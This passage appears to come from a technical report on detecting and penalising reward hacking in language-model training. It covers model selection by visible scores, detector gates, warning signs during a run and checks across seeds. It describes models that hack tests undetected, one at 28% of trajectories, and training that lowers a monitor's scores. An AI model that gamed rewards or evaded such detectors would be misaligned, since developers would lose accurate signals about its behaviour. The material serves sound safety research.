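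### Choosing a model by visible metrics

Developers usually train several models and deploy the one that looks best. Ward and colleagues tested this on the arithmetic task, using only information that a developer would have:

score = reward − 2 × (rate of detected hacks)

Among the models trained without GRAFT, one trained with a penalty scored best, even though it hacked on 28% of trajectories. The detector missed its hacks, so they increased the reward without reducing the score.

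Suppose an honest model solves 75% of problems, and another solves 65% but hacks a further 28% undetected. With a reward of 1 for passing, their scores are 0.75 and 0.93, so a developer who chooses by score picks the model that cheats. Tuning a gate to maximise the same score also favours settings that allow more undetected hacks.

This can happen even with a reward that has no deliberate loophole. In Wong and colleagues' biography environment, the intended score combines detail, factual correctness and writing quality. A model trained with no monitor on a reward that counted detail twice got 1.46 on the intended score, although only 11% of its claims were correct on average. With the best judge-based gate, the score was lower, at 1.25, even though more of the claims (32%) were correct.

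A test with the loophole closed avoids part of this problem. Ward and colleagues measured arithmetic performance without the editable files, and Wong and colleagues changed the name of the test function during evaluation. These tests measure real ability but not how often a model cheats when it can. To measure that, developers should run a stratified audit of each leading candidate in the environment that still has the loophole.

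### Warning signs during a run

| Sign | First response |
|---|---|
| The act zone shrinks | Audit the clean zone before relaxing the gate |
| The band grows | Label a sample from it, then refit the detector or pause the run |
| More of the act zone is clean | Recalibrate, which will usually raise the upper edge |
| More of the clean zone is unwanted | Recheck the labels, then lower the clean edge or retrain the detector |
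| The effective batch shrinks | Sample more attempts or add easier problems |
| Seeds give different results | Run more seeds and read rollouts from the worst one |

A shrinking act zone can mean fewer hacks, more missed hacks, or fewer false flags. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the probe flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start and almost none by step 400. The model never hacked during that run, so every flag was false. A dashboard that reported flags as hacks would have wrongly shown a large drop in hacking.

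The solve rate helps interpret such a drop. Wong and colleagues found that 12 of their 670 training runs degenerated, some into blank responses or programs that printed "Hello, world!". Typically, the penalties and the correct answers disappeared together. If both fall together, the developers should stop the run and restart from an earlier checkpoint with a smaller penalty.

The effective batch is the number of rollouts with a non-zero advantage, which can be much smaller than the number that pass the gate. Suppose screening removes 56 of 256 rollouts, and 60 of the remaining 200 are in five groups where all the remaining rollouts have the same reward. Only the other 140 then contribute to learning. If extra attempts don't restore the batch, the gate may be screening too much, and a penalty may work better. For a routing gate, developers should count only the rollouts that update the retained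 weights.

Measuring variation across seeds takes more runs than most experiments have. If none of ten runs breaks out, the true breakout rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Four of the ten runs with perfect screening broke out, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Developers should report how many runs broke out, along with the average hacking rate.

Developers should also test the gate on seeds they did not use to build the detector. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then used it to penalise hacking in new runs. When they reused the original three seeds, training did not shift the probe's scores. With seven new seeds, training lowered the scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.
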